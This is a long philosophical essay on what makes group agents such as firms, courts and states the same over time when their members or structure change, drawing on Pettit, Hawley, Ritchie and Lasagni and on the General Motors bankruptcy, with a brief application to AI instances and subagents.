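# How group agents persist when their members are replaced and when they create subagents

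## Group agents and the question of whether they stay the same

A group agent is a collective, usually a firm, court or state, that forms its own judgments and goals and acts on them. People sign contracts with group agents, sue them and blame them for things that happened long ago, much as they would a single person. Many group agents outlast any human being, and over that time all their members are replaced. Is the group at the end the same one as at the beginning, and if so, what makes it the same? Philosophers have argued over this since Aristotle, and courts face the question when someone seeks compensation for an old wrong.

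### Groups, sets and agents

The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes groups from mere sets by what happens when their members change. A group can keep its identity while its members come and go, but a set is defined by its elements, so if one of five people in a lift steps out, the remaining four are a different set. Jansen (2007), in *The Diachronic Identity of Social Entities*, finds evidence for this contrast in ordinary speech. We can truly say that the Italian national football team won the World Cup in 1934, 1938, 1982 and 2006, although nobody who played in 1934 played in 2006, and that the House of Lords has met in Westminster for centuries. Neither statement could be true if the team were just the set of its players, or the House the set of its lords. This is evidence about how people talk, and someone who thinks a group is nothing beyond its members will try to explain it away.

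Many groups are not agents. A football club's supporters, for example, may continue as a group for generations without ever holding a view as a body. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) is about groups that avow a purpose. When the members of such a group vote on several connected questions, the majority verdicts can contradict one another even though each voter is consistent, and nobody can act sensibly on contradictory verdicts. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose has to make its judgments consistent at the collective level, and that a group which does this is a subject with intentions of its own. A group agent therefore has positions that differ from a headcount of its members' views, and it can keep or lose those positions when the members change.

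### How fast the members go

Suppose that a firm replaces 20% of its staff every year and that the leavers are a random draw, so that a founder is as likely to go as last year's recruit. Each year 80% of whoever is left from the original staff stays on. After *n* years the share still there is 0.8 to the power *n*:

- after 3 years, 0.8³ = 0.512, or about half;
- after 10 years, 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%;
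- after 20 years, 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012, or about 1%.

A firm that began with 1,000 people would, on average, still have about 107 of them after ten years, 12 after twenty, and one after thirty-one.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that turnover is random. If the same fifth of the posts turned over every year while everyone else stayed, 80% of the original staff would still work there after a decade. Real firms presumably fall somewhere in between. Either way, four in five of this year's staff also worked there last year, so the change is gradual.

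An elected body's membership can change all at once, and such bodies differ in whether they are then counted as the same body or a new one. Jansen's examples are the United States Senate, which people treat as one perpetual body with new members, and the United States Congress, which gets a new number after each election (the 110th began in 2007). The German parliament also gets a new number after each election.

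### What "the same" means

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the standard terms for two senses of "the same". Things are qualitatively identical when they exactly resemble each other, and numerically identical when they are one thing. A firm that has tripled in size and dropped its original product may be numerically the same firm while hardly resembling its old self, and two branches of a chain can look exactly alike and still be two branches. Persistence means being one and the same thing at an earlier and a later time, so it is a matter of numerical identity. Jansen warns that people also use "identity" for a feeling of belonging, as with a national identity. Such feelings often help to keep a group going, but they are different from its persistence.

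Numerical identity can hold at a single time or across time. "The firm that owns this factory is the firm that rents the office upstairs" is a claim about one moment, while "The firm that owns this factory is the firm that built it in 1950" links two moments. Nearly all the difficulties concern identity across time, partly because the logic of identity is strict. Everything is identical to itself, and if *a* is *b*, then *b* is *a*. Identity is also transitive, so if *a* is *b* and *b* is *c*, then *a* is *c*. Rough resemblance and having most members in common are not transitive. The firm in the arithmetic above shares 80% of its staff with the firm of the year before, every year, but only about 1% with the firm of twenty years before. Being the same firm therefore cannot mean having mostly the same people, at least when one compares two distant dates directly.

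The best-known puzzle about identity over time is the ship of Theseus. According to Plutarch, in *Theseus* (1914 translation), the Athenians preserved the hero's thirty-oared galley down to the time of Demetrius Phalereus, who governed the city from 317 to 307 BC. They replaced the old timbers with sound ones as they decayed. The ship became philosophers' stock example in disputes about growth, with some saying that it remained the same vessel and others that it did not. The puzzle applies to groups if they are like material things in the relevant way. Fine (2020), in *The Identity of Social Groups*, thinks that social groups have the same general nature as material things, and that how a group can remain the same when its members change is the same kind of question as how a material thing can remain the same when its parts change.

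Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), made the puzzle harder by supposing that a man had kept the old planks as they were removed and then put them together again in the same order. There would then be two ships, a repaired one with an unbroken history in the form of the original and a rebuilt one with all of the original's matter. If form alone makes a ship the same, Hobbes argued, both are the original ship, which is absurd because they are two. He also rejected the idea that matter alone decides. The matter of a human body is always changing, so the man who sins would never be the man who is punished, and a city that made laws in one age and repealed them in another would not be one city. He thought this would throw all civil rights into confusion.

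Hobbes's own solution was that the answer depends on the name under which we ask. He took "ship" to name matter in a certain shape, so when no old plank is left, it is numerically another ship. But a city is the same as long as its acts "proceed continually from the same institution", whoever the men in it may be. Hobbes thus gave opposite answers about the two, which is easy to miss because people so often use the ship as a picture of the state.

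Hobbes's two ships are a case of fission, in which one thing becomes two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the case asymmetrical because the ships' claims to be the original rest on different grounds. One ship was gradually repaired, and the other was built from the original planks. The division of an amoeba is symmetrical, since both halves have the same claim. Groups can divide in either way. A law partnership may split into two equal halves, each with a share of the partners and clients, or most of a firm's people may leave to start a new one while the old firm keeps its charter and name. Fission risks a contradiction, because two things cannot both be numerically identical to the one they came from. Fusion is the reverse process, in which two or more groups become one, as in a merger.

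Groups can also stop and start again. Poland disappeared as an independent state in 1795, when Austria, Prussia and Russia had divided its territory. It regained independence in 1918, lost it again in 1939 and has been an independent state since 1945, each time with different borders, a different population and a different constitution. Jansen holds that it was still the same Poland because the Poles wanted it to be. He does not think that wanting is always enough. Anybody who announced the return of an ancient kingdom would fail without recognition from others, and because identity is transitive, at most one body at a time can be the re-established original.

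In some cases there may be no fact about whether a group is still the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a club that changes its rules, membership and location over many years. Some philosophers would say that it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the later club is the original one. Others reply that the vagueness is in the names, and that the question has a definite answer once it is clear exactly what each name refers to.

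### Three questions in one

The question "Is it still the same company?" can mean three different things. A clerk at the companies registry wants to know whether it is the same entity. A customer with an old injury wants to know whether it still answers for its past acts, including its debts, its crimes and the harm it did. A pensioner who thinks the company has lost its way wants to know whether it still pursues its goals and honours its commitments. A commitment here is any judgment, promise or policy that the group adopted to constrain what it does later.

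Aristotle, in *Politics*, separates the question of whether a state remains the same from the question of whether it should keep its agreements. He reports a dispute that arose when a democracy replaced an oligarchy or a tyranny: some people refused to fulfil old contracts, arguing that the tyrant had made them, not the state. Aristotle compares a state to a chorus. The same performers can make up a tragic chorus and then a comic one, and we call these different choruses because the arrangement has changed. He concludes that the sameness of a state lies chiefly in the sameness of its constitution, whether or not the inhabitants are the same. On this account the democracy is a new state, but Aristotle does not conclude that it is free of the old contracts. Whether a state ought to keep its engagements when the form of government changes is, he writes, "quite another question", and he leaves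 it open. Whether the new government will in fact pay is a further question, since a government can default on a debt it owes or pay one it never owed.

Inheritance shows that responsibility can pass from one person to another. Jansen points out that nobody can be her own heir, so whoever inherits a debt is a different person from the one who left it. Similarly, an organisation can have a successor, which takes over its assets, business or role. According to Diamantis, in *Successor Identity*, criminal law makes a corporation that results from a merger, consolidation or spin-off liable for all the crimes of all the corporations that went into it. Diamantis objects that this rule is too coarse and sometimes unjust, but it does not require the old and new corporations to be the same one. A firm can also stop being liable without being replaced. When the time limit for a lawsuit runs out, the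 firm no longer has to answer in court for what it did, but nobody thinks it has become a different firm.

The three answers differ for General Motors. In July 2009 a bankruptcy judge allowed the old corporation, "Old GM", to sell most of its assets to a new company, "New GM". The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York later described the sale as "free and clear of liens, claims, encumbrances, and interests", with limited exceptions. Old GM took the name Motors Liquidation Company. Legally, the seller and the buyer were two separate entities. Judged by its goals, though, the car maker continued almost without interruption, and the American Bankruptcy Institute observed that it "essentially remained in business".

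The parties fought over responsibility for the past. Some of Old GM's cars had a defective ignition switch, and people who had suffered losses or injuries sued New GM. In April 2015 the bankruptcy court blocked many of the claims under the sale order, although it also found that these plaintiffs had not received the notice of the sale that due process required. The Second Circuit disagreed in *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016). Heilman's *Elliott, et al. v. General Motors LLC* summarises the ruling as holding that Old GM had a duty to notify the owners of cars with defects that it knew of or should have known of, and that the sale order could not stop those owners from pursuing New GM. The ruling let the claims go ahead but did not find that New GM had to pay. Because it was based on the lack of proper notice, the judges did not need to hold that the two companies were really one. Still,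 the question of whether the claims could proceed is not entirely separate from the question of whether the company stayed the same. The American Bankruptcy Institute thought that the continuity of the business made the result easier to accept, and was unsure whether the court would have treated an unrelated buyer the same way.

### The same questions about AI systems

Members can be replaced much faster in AI systems. A model is a trained AI network with a fixed set of numerical weights, and a company can run many copies of it at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own working text, which includes its instructions and the record of what it has done so far. An instance that acts as an agent may also create a subagent, another agent that does part of the task and usually disappears afterwards. On a long job, all the instances can be replaced within an afternoon. Because every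 instance of a model runs on the same weights, a new instance resembles the old one far more closely than one clerk resembles another, but its only access to the earlier work is through whatever text or files reach it. Again, close resemblance is not numerical identity. One can ask whether the system that finishes a job is the one that began it, whether it is responsible for what a discarded subagent did, and whether it is still pursuing the original goal. These questions may have different answers, as they did for General Motors.

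### Five views

Philosophers and lawyers have given five main answers to the question of what makes a group the same group over time. Some say that a group is simply its members. Others say that it stays the same through a structure of roles that different people can fill. Lasagni's *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (2024), for example, describes groups as structured wholes that can't be reduced to either their members or their organisation alone. On a third view, which builds on Pettit's work, a group agent lasts as long as it keeps to the judgments and policies it has adopted. A fourth answer is that a corporation or state lasts because the law makes it last. Lawyers can point here to perpetual succession, the rule that a corporation continues unchanged when its members die, leave or are replaced. Finally, some doubt that one answer fits all purposes, since a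 creditor and a historian may have good reasons to disagree about whether a group is still the same.

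## The view that a group is its members

The simplest of the five views is that a group is just the people in it. On this view, a book group of six is those six readers, and the Supreme Court of the United States is its nine justices. The obvious objection is that a group can persist while its members come and go. Defenders have answers to this, but the answers have more drawbacks than they first appear to.

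### Why identify a group with people

The two sides disagree about which thing has the features we ascribe to groups. They hardly disagree about what exists, as Hawley points out in *Social Mereology*, and both accept that the readers exist. If the readers can have those features, there is no need to add a further entity and explain how it is related to them.

The view also makes it easy to say where a group is and how it does things. Hawley's book group fits into a kitchen and makes enough noise to wake the baby, and it also has prestige in the village. If the group is the readers, there is no puzzle about how one thing can be both noisy and prestigious. Even Gabriel Uzquiano, who rejects the view, grants that a group and its members are closely tied. *The Chief Supreme Court Justice* (López de Sa 2007) quotes his observation that the Court is wherever its justices are, and that it seems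 to meet whenever enough of them meet under the official rules.

The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben objected in 1983 that a group can be somewhere its members are not. The International Red Cross, he argued, can be at its headquarters at night, when the building is empty, and is not in its employees' homes, where the people are. Hawley replies that individuals have official locations too. A woman may owe tax in a district while she is away from it, and nobody infers that the taxpayer and the woman are separate beings. This reply seems right about registered addresses. Firms and universities are harder, because they seem to consist partly of buildings and equipment. Hawley mostly sets them aside, but she suggests that "the university" might refer either to the people or to a larger whole that includes the buildings.

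### Sums, sets and pluralities

Philosophers have worked out the view in three ways. On Hawley's version, a group is a sum, or fusion, of its members. It is a large material object that has people as parts, much as a dog has cells as parts. Hawley explicitly holds that a sum can change its parts. Dogs and mountains gain and lose parts, and nobody concludes that cells are not parts of dogs. Critics often assume that a sum has its parts essentially, so that the first resignation would destroy the group, and Lasagni nonetheless lists Hawley among those who tie a group's survival to the same members.

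Another objection to treating a group as the sum of its members is that parthood is transitive. If Justice Breyer is part of the Court and his arm is part of him, then his arm is part of the Court. Hawley accepts this conclusion and would count eighteen arms among the Court's parts. But an arm is not a member, since it has no vote. She leaves it to constitutional lawyers to say which parts are members, just as physiologists say which parts of a dog are organs.

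This is a good defence of the claim that members are parts, but it explains very little about persistence. A dog stays the same dog while it stays alive, and biologists can tell us roughly what that involves. We can know that employees are parts of a firm without knowing what the firm's equivalent of staying alive is. Hawley favours four-dimensionalism, the theory that objects extend through time as they do through space. On this theory, there are vast numbers of overlapping groups with different beginnings and ends, and natural facts, together with our interests and conventions, determine which of them we are talking about, rather than the list of members.

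A set of members looks even less promising, because a set cannot change its elements. Nikk Effingham's solution is to put time into the set. Lasagni describes his groups as sets of ordered pairs, each consisting of an instant and the set of people who are members at that instant. Take a partnership of Ann and Ben in which Cal replaces Ben in 2006. With years in place of instants, it would be:

{(2005, {Ann, Ben}), (2006, {Ann, Cal})}

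The whole set never changes. Turnover just means that the set pairs different times with different people. Effingham also adds possible worlds so that the theory covers what might have happened, such as Ben staying on.

The set represents the turnover accurately but does not explain it. Another set pairs 2005 with Ann and Ben and 2006 with the Boston Red Sox, and set theory alone cannot explain why the first set is a partnership and the second is not. Sets are also usually thought to be abstract, which makes the noise in the kitchen harder to explain, unless sets are located where their elements are, as some philosophers believe.

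On the third version, the group is the people taken together, or a plurality, rather than a single object. Pagano (2023) reports that the vast majority of philosophers take a group to be one thing, and counts Horden and López de Sa among the minority who take it to be many. Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, explains the idea with an imaginary climbing club founded by Bear, Ponyo and Gattsu. "The club met on Saturday" is then a statement about those three, just as "Bear and Ponyo wrote the rulebook" is a statement about two people who wrote it together, not about a third thing made up of both. People who hold this view can still say that the club exists, since the founders exist and the club is them.

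The simplest account of a group is that it is identical to its members, but this account is the hardest to reconcile with changes in membership. In Hanschmann's story, a club's three members are Gattsu, Bear and Ponyo, and the club continues after Gattsu dies in 2011. Three people cannot be identical to two, so on this view the club that continues cannot be the original one.

### When the members change

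The Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, twenty-one years before Breyer joined the Court. If the Court is the nine people who sat on it in 1994, then Breyer helped decide *Roe*, which is false. The Court also cannot be both the nine justices of 1973 and the nine of 1994, because identity is transitive and they would then be the same nine people.

The main reply, which López de Sa defends, is that a group's name can refer to different people at different times. "The Chief Justice" refers at any time to whoever holds the post then. The Chief Justice swore in Lincoln in 1861 and Obama in 2009, but these were two different people. Perhaps "the Supreme Court" works in the same way and refers at any time to the people who are its members then. "The Court decided *Roe*" would be true because of what the justices of 1973 did, and "the Court has nine members" would be about the present justices.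 The Court's membership could then change without any plurality changing its members.

López de Sa's account is hard to fault as a description of how we talk, but it gives up persistence in the strict sense. When the Court overruled *Roe* in 2022, it was natural to say that it had reversed itself. On his account, one group of people overruled another, and the two groups had no members in common. The name still picks people out in the same way, by a post and the rules for filling it.

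In *Pluralities, Counterparts, and Groups*, Wilhelm proposes a related theory on which a group is roughly a plurality at a single time. What is true of the group's past and future depends on its counterparts, which are suitably related pluralities at other times. This lets us say that today's Court decided *Roe*. But the theory still needs an account of what makes the justices of 1973 a counterpart of today's justices, and that account can't rely on shared members because the two groups have none.

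### Two groups with the same members

Uzquiano's best-known argument against the view uses two groups that have the same members at the same time, so it does not depend on turnover. Suppose that the Senate appoints all nine Supreme Court justices, and nobody else, to a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics. If a group is its members, the Court and the committee are one group. But they meet at different times under different rules, have different powers, and may make conflicting decisions. By Leibniz's law, if *a* is *b*, then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. The Court is sometimes in session when the committee is not, so they are different groups.

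The argument applies to pluralities, and to sums if no two sums can have all the same parts. As stated, it does not apply to Effingham's sets. The Court's set includes a pair for 1973 and the committee's does not, so the sets differ even while the Court and the committee have the same members.

One reply is that the nine are in session *as the Court* and are not in session *as the committee*, so nothing is both true and false of them. Uzquiano answers that we would then have to accept that the committee is in session as the Supreme Court, which sounds wrong. He also gives an argument that does not seem to allow an "as" qualification. The ethics committee is one of the committees that the Senate assembled. If the Court is the ethics committee, the Court is one of those committees. But none of them has the power to interpret the constitution, so the Court would lack that power too, which is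 absurd.

López de Sa answers with a parallel argument about one person. Suppose the committee's members elect the Chief Justice as their Head. The Head is then one of the people they have elected, and the Head is the Chief Justice. The next premise is that none of the people they have elected presides when the Senate tries a president on impeachment. It follows that the Chief Justice does not preside, which is false. Nobody would try to avoid this conclusion by saying that the Head and the Chief Justice are two people sharing a body. López de Sa claims only that the two arguments are either both sound or both unsound, and does not say where they go wrong. The false premise in both is probably the one with "none" in it. One of the people elected by the committee does preside at impeachments, though not because the committee elected him. Similarly, the nine people on the ethics committee do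 have the power to interpret the constitution, though not as a committee.

Hawley defends the same parallel with the example of Boris Johnson, who was one man with two jobs when he was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament from 2015 to 2016. She would likewise say that two transport boards in Massachusetts with all the same members are one group with two jobs. She argues that anyone who counts two boards has equal reason to count the Mayor and the MP as two material objects in the place where Johnson is standing.

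The parallel is convincing for meetings and powers but weaker for judgments, which matter most if the group is an agent. Suppose that five justices favour a ban on outside income and four oppose it, and that the Court decides by majority while the committee has to be unanimous. The Court then favours the ban and the committee does not, although no justice has changed her mind or contradicted herself. If Johnson had supported a runway as Mayor and opposed it as an MP, we would want to know what he really thought. But once we know that the justices are split five to four, there is no further question about what the nine really think. A defender can still say that the nine favour the ban "as the Court", but that phrase relies on a voting rule, and without the rule we cannot work out the group's position from its members' opinions. This is Pettit's point about headcounts from the previous section,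 and it is a difficulty for the view that a group is its members.

### Groups that seem to need particular people

Many opponents of the view hold that a group survives turnover by keeping its structure or its function. Greenwood (2019), in *On the Persistence of Social Groups*, doubts this and offers two counterexamples. Lasagni reads Greenwood as objecting that such accounts overlook groups that need particular members. If the claim is that every group persists in this way, one good counterexample refutes it.

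Musical duos and bands are a fair test of this view. Hanschmann imagines another musician taking Paul Simon's place in Simon & Garfunkel and performing all his duties. He thinks the group would no longer exist, even though its structure and function would be intact. Lasagni discusses Florence and the Machine, which fans still regarded as the same band after it lost its drummer in 2018. If the singer, Florence Welch, had left instead, they would probably have said it was not the same band.

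But "not the same" might only mean that the band would be very different. Lasagni admits that a fan's intuition may not be enough for a philosophical argument. She also replies on behalf of the structural view that a place in a structure can be reserved for a particular person, so a band without Florence would fail to fill its own structure. This reply risks being merely a matter of definition, since a place that only Florence can fill is hard to distinguish from a plain requirement that Florence be there. It still has content because the reservation needs a basis, such as a record contract or an agreement among the members, and we can check whether one exists.

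Lasagni's other example is the Italian party Forza Italia, which she suggests may have needed its leader, Silvio Berlusconi. The party carried on under Antonio Tajani after Berlusconi died in 2023, which is a reason to be wary of intuition here.

So the duo is probably a counterexample to the claim that a group always persists if it keeps the same roles and functions and competent people fill them. It gives little support to the view that a group is its members, because Florence and the Machine continued after a drummer left. It hardly bears on courts, firms and states, whose rules provide for replacing anybody.

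### A promise by people who have left

Suppose that in 1990 the five trustees of a charity promise a village school an annual grant for forty years. By 2020 all five have retired and five others have replaced them. Does the board still owe the school the grant?

On the plural version, the five retired trustees made the promise, not the present five. "The board promised" is still true, but only in the way that "the Chief Justice swore in Lincoln" is true even though today's Chief Justice didn't do it. *Dissertation Summary*, an outline of a doctoral thesis on how groups persist, raises the same worry about governments. If the present United States government is not the one that acted in the past, it is hard to see how it could deserve blame for those acts or have obligations because of them. Taken literally, the plural version also implies that the school should turn to the wrong people, the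 retired trustees, who no longer control the charity's money.

The other versions do better. If the board is a sum that can change its parts, or one of Effingham's sets, then the same thing existed in 1990 and 2020, and it can be what made the promise. But the sum or set has that history because of whatever links the earlier members to the later ones, and these theories don't explain that link.

None of this shows that the present trustees may stop paying, since debts can be inherited. They took on an office that came with duties, and they control money that the charity had already pledged. Those are good reasons to pay the school, and they would apply to anyone who held the office.

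## The view that a group is its structure of roles

The charity's new trustees have to pay the school because of the office they hold, which existed before they took it up. Philosophers called structuralists base their account of groups on facts like this. In their view, an organised group consists of people filling related roles, and it can stay the same group when other people fill those roles.

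### Roles and the people who fill them

Ritchie gives a leading version of the view in *Social Structures and the Ontology of Social Groups* (2020). *The Metaphysics of Organized Groups With a Look Toward Corporate Moral Responsibility* (Costigan 2023) explains that Ritchie represents a structure as a diagram, with dots for the positions in a group and lines for the relations between them. In a committee, lines from the secretary to each member could show that the secretary takes attendance. Ritchie said on the philosophy podcast Elucidations that many of these relations involve power, such as the authority to appoint or dismiss somebody. Others do not, as when a baseball catcher returns the ball to the pitcher.

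On Ritchie's account, a group exists when particular people occupy the positions in a structure and stand in the structure's relations to one another. She calls this realising the structure. To be a member is to occupy a position in the structure. The structure alone is not the group, since thousands of different committees share the structure of a chair, a secretary and some ordinary members.

A hypothetical court has one chief and eight associates. Each judge has one vote, five votes decide a case, and the chief chairs the meetings and chooses who writes the court's opinion. In 2000, the chief is A and the associates are B to I. Starting in 2002, one judge retires every two years, and a newcomer takes the seat the same day.

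| Year | Chief | Associates | Judges left from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | A | B, C, D, E, F, G, H, I | 9 |
| 2008 | M | J, K, L, E, F, G, H, I | 5 |
| 2018 | M | J, K, L, N, O, P, Q, R | 0 |

The court of 2018 has no members in common with the court of 2000. But there were a chief and eight associates throughout, with the same votes and powers, and M stands to the associates exactly as A did. So on Ritchie's account they are the same court. The speed of the change makes no difference, because if nine newcomers had taken all nine seats at noon one day, somebody would still have filled every role without a break. Having exactly the same structure is also transitive, unlike having most members in common, so a series of small changes in membership cannot produce a different court.

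### What the structure explains

The same idea explains how groups can differ even when they share all their members. Uzquiano's Supreme Court and ethics committee consist of the same nine people, but the relations among the nine differ, so they realise two structures and form two groups. Two committees with identical internal rules can also differ in structure, because Ritchie counts relations to other bodies as part of it. For example, one may report to the Senate and the other to a university. Noyes, Keil and colleagues, including Ritchie, argue in *Same people, different group* (2023) that social structures are a central part of our concepts of groups. Their claim is about how people think of groups, so a critic could accept it and still hold that there is nothing to a group except the people.

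Structure also explains how the court and the committee can reach different judgments with the same nine members, because each group's voting rule is part of its structure. *On What Makes a Social Group a Group Agent* argues more generally that whatever turns a social group into an agent must include its structure.

Vacancies are hard to describe if a group is just its members, because nothing about eight people shows that there should be a ninth. For a structuralist, a vacancy is a position that nobody occupies. But Ritchie's original account requires an occupant for every position, so a court with one vacancy might seem to no longer exist. She can avoid this result in two ways. Several people may share a position, so we can treat "associate" as a single position that seven or eight people hold. One person may also hold two positions, so a senior associate can do the chief's work until a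 new chief arrives.

Neither solution helps when everybody leaves. Costigan imagines all nine justices retiring before anyone can appoint successors. He thinks that the Supreme Court would still exist, with its powers suspended, and that the next justices would join the same court. Ritchie could answer that the court would stop existing and then start again, as Poland did. Costigan replies by comparing two university basketball teams. The university disbands the first in a budget crisis and re-establishes it later. The second loses all its players when they graduate, but it keeps its coach, who has new players lined up for the autumn. It does seem wrong to say that the second team stopped existing for the summer. Costigan concludes that groups are abstract things made by humans, which can exist without members for a time. This may be right about the court as an institution, but even if an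 empty court survives, it cannot act, because it cannot hear a case or form a judgment.

### When the structure changes

The main difficulty for the view is that organisations also change their structure. Ritchie said in the Elucidations interview that the Supreme Court has been around since 1789. It had six seats then and has had nine since 1869. Treating "associate" as one position allows for changes in the number of seats, but not for changes in how a body votes or who reports to whom. If a group had to keep exactly the same structure, no committee could survive a change to its voting rule, and no firm could survive opening a new department.

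Ritchie accepts that groups can survive changes of structure but, as Lasagni points out, does not say which ones. Her formal criterion is little help. Under it, two groups are identical if and only if, at every time and in every possible situation, they have the same structure and the same people in the same positions. Epstein objects in *What are social groups?* (2017) that a group could meet this condition even if its structure changed radically from each moment to the next. Because the criterion compares whole histories, we could apply it to the courts of 2000 and 2018 only if we already knew whether they belong to one history, which is what we wanted to find out.

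Lasagni's own answer begins with the members. A role can restrict who may fill it, for example to accountants, or to one person, as with the singer in Florence and the Machine. Lasagni infers that keeping the same structure is not always enough for a group to persist, because someone who does not meet a role's restriction could take it over while the roles and the restriction stay the same.

One could object that the restriction is part of the structure, so a band with another singer has not kept its structure. Lasagni replies that a structure and its membership conditions can remain while the people present fail to meet them. But on Ritchie's account, someone who fails to meet the conditions of a role does not occupy it. So Lasagni has shown that a structure with membership conditions is not sufficient by itself, but a structuralist can still say that it is sufficient when people who meet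 those conditions fill its roles.

Her argument that the same structure is not necessary either relies on what she calls the grounds of a structure. These are the social facts that make it what it is, such as a charter, a contract, an agreement among the members or a habit. Lasagni suggests that a group survives any change of structure that is consistent with its grounds. Her test case is a committee that picks the winner of a competition and switches from majority voting to unanimity:

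- If the charter forbids unanimity, the committee that votes unanimously is numerically a different one.
- If the charter permits both methods, or leaves the choice to the members, it is the same committee.
- If the charter does not mention a change, such as the election of a spokesperson, the committee survives unless the change conflicts with some other ground. There would be a conflict if an outside authority decided all appointments.

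The last two verdicts are plausible, but the first is not. Lasagni herself expects that a committee that votes in a way its charter forbids would probably incur sanctions, and it would be odd to impose them on a committee that had just come into existence. If a forbidden change ended the old committee, a group could escape its charter by violating it.

Another problem is that a group's grounds can change along with its structure. After a referendum in September 2020, Italy cut its parliament from 945 members to 600. Lasagni counts it as the same parliament because the cut was compatible with the constitution. But the constitution had set the old numbers, so Italy had to amend it, and the amendment changed one of the parliament's grounds. Lasagni suggests that a group can survive this as well if the amendment is consistent with whatever gives the ground its authority. If a company's statute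 is binding because all the members agreed to it, for example, they can change it by another unanimous decision. She leaves open how to identify unwritten grounds, and what to say when they change without anyone deciding to change them, as the habits and beliefs that shape a family often do.

A state may also replace its entire constitution, as France did when it founded its Fifth Republic. Jansen thinks that in many such cases the facts fit two descriptions equally well, and that the group can choose whether to treat the earlier body as part of its own past or as a mere precursor. On this view, the structure and even the rules behind it do not always settle whether the group has persisted.

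### A firm that reorganises everything

Imagine a firm with 400 employees that makes pumps and has departments for design, manufacturing and sales. The directors replace these with separate divisions for farm pumps, ship pumps and fire pumps, each with its own designers, builders and salespeople. Almost everybody gets a new manager and a new job description, but nobody leaves, and the firm goes on selling pumps to the same customers.

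This is surely the same firm. A strict structuralist has to deny that, unless the departments were never part of the structure that determines the firm's identity. Perhaps that structure is only that shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers, who direct the staff. The reorganisation doesn't change this structure, but countless other firms share it. Including more detail in the structure would help distinguish one firm from another, but would also reduce how much change a firm could survive.

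Lasagni can get the right answer more easily, since the bylaws presumably let the directors reorganise departments. But if the bylaws required a shareholders' vote and the directors forgot to hold one, then on her account the old firm would no longer exist. The shareholders could reasonably complain that the directors had broken their firm's rules, but hardly that the firm had ceased to exist.

### A rival with the same organisation chart

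If a competitor copied every job title and reporting line in the pump maker's new organisation chart and hired 400 people of its own, nobody would think the two were one firm. They are also two firms on Ritchie's account, because a group is a particular realisation of a structure, and different people realise the structure in each firm. A chart also leaves out the routines people follow in their jobs, so the competitor might work quite differently.

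The case gets harder if people move between the firms. If they changed places one by one over twenty years, each taking the corresponding job in the other firm, every newcomer would join colleagues who were already at work, so we could follow each firm through the exchange. But suppose that all 800 changed places overnight. The next morning, each group of 400 would be working together in the same roles as before, but in the other firm's building. Going by structure and members, we would have to say that the two groups had swapped buildings, names and customers. Yet if each person had resigned from their own firm and signed a contract with the other, we would say that the firms had swapped staff. Which description is right depends on how people came to hold their positions, and the chart does not show that.

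Epstein treats this kind of history as part of what a group is. He finds it plausible that courts, corporate boards and teams have their origins essentially, so that a board formed by one act could not have been formed by another. On this view, if different founders set up the pump maker in 1950 and its rival in 2010, the two are different firms however alike they become. He adds that for many groups it is also essential that members join in a particular way, such as by election or appointment. Ritchie likewise thinks that causal origin plausibly matters, in a passage that Lasagni quotes, and allows that the intentions of members and of outsiders with authority might matter too.

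We cannot tell from its origin alone whether a firm founded in 1950 still exists, and if the pump maker split in two, both halves would trace back to the same founding. Continuous operation is better evidence that a firm has lasted, but it is not decisive. A firm can close for a year and reopen, and New GM kept the car business running although it was legally a different company from Old GM.

A test based on how people joined works better in these cases. The pump maker's shareholders elected its directors, and the directors or their managers hired its staff, in a chain that goes back to the founders. The rival's employees belong to a different chain, even if they do identical work. But the test works less well for states. Nobody appoints a general who seizes power, but foreign lenders usually still treat the country as the one that borrowed from them.

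## The view that a group agent lasts as long as it keeps to its commitments

On the third view, a group agent lasts as long as it keeps to its commitments. The group agent is a single point of view, made up of the judgments and goals that the group treats as binding when it makes its next decision. All the members and the organisation chart may change, provided that this point of view continues. For example, when a general takes power in a country that has borrowed money, the lenders do not much mind how he did so, but they want him to treat the country's earlier promise to repay them as binding on him.

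The view draws mostly on Pettit's work, although he mainly wants to explain what makes a group an agent at all. Some of the view's difficulties come from confusing that question with the question of what makes a group the same agent as before.

### Three votes that do not fit together

Pettit imagines a political party that announces in March that it will not raise taxes if it gets into government. In June it announces that it will increase defence spending, and in September it has to decide whether to increase other spending too. It decides each question by majority vote. With three members, the votes might be:

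| Member | March: raise taxes? | June: more for defence? | September: more for other things? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, less |
| B | No | No, less | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the government currently raises 100 in tax, spends 40 on defence and 60 on everything else, and will not borrow. A would move 5 from other spending to defence, and B would move 5 the other way. C would raise taxes by 10 and split the money equally. All three budgets balance. But the party has voted for taxes of 100, defence spending of 45 and other spending of 65. The spending adds up to 110, so the party cannot carry out all its decisions.

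The party could drop any one of the three positions, but two of its three members would object each time. B and C want the increase in other spending, A and B oppose a tax rise, and A and C want more for defence. Voting again on each issue therefore won't help. If the party stands by what it decided in March and June, it has to overrule its present majority on other spending. Pettit thinks it may occasionally revoke an earlier decision instead. But if it did so whenever an earlier decision conflicted with the latest vote, its decisions would never constrain it, and he thinks it would become a laughing stock. A party that wants members and voters to take it seriously must sometimes keep to earlier decisions that its present majority opposes. Courts do something similar when they follow precedent.

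The party has committed itself to making its opinions fit together, because it claims to pursue a purpose. The country's population has made no such commitment, so nobody could accuse it of breaking one if a poll found the same three majorities there.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List published an early theorem about this in 2002. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) summarizes later results as showing that roughly any procedure that fixes the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue is liable to fail in the same way. He suggests that the easiest remedy is to treat each vote as a straw vote. The members compare the result with their earlier decisions and adopt it provisionally if it is consistent with them. If it isn't, they find the smallest set of decisions that conflict and discuss which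 to give up. If nobody will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

### Who is being inconsistent?

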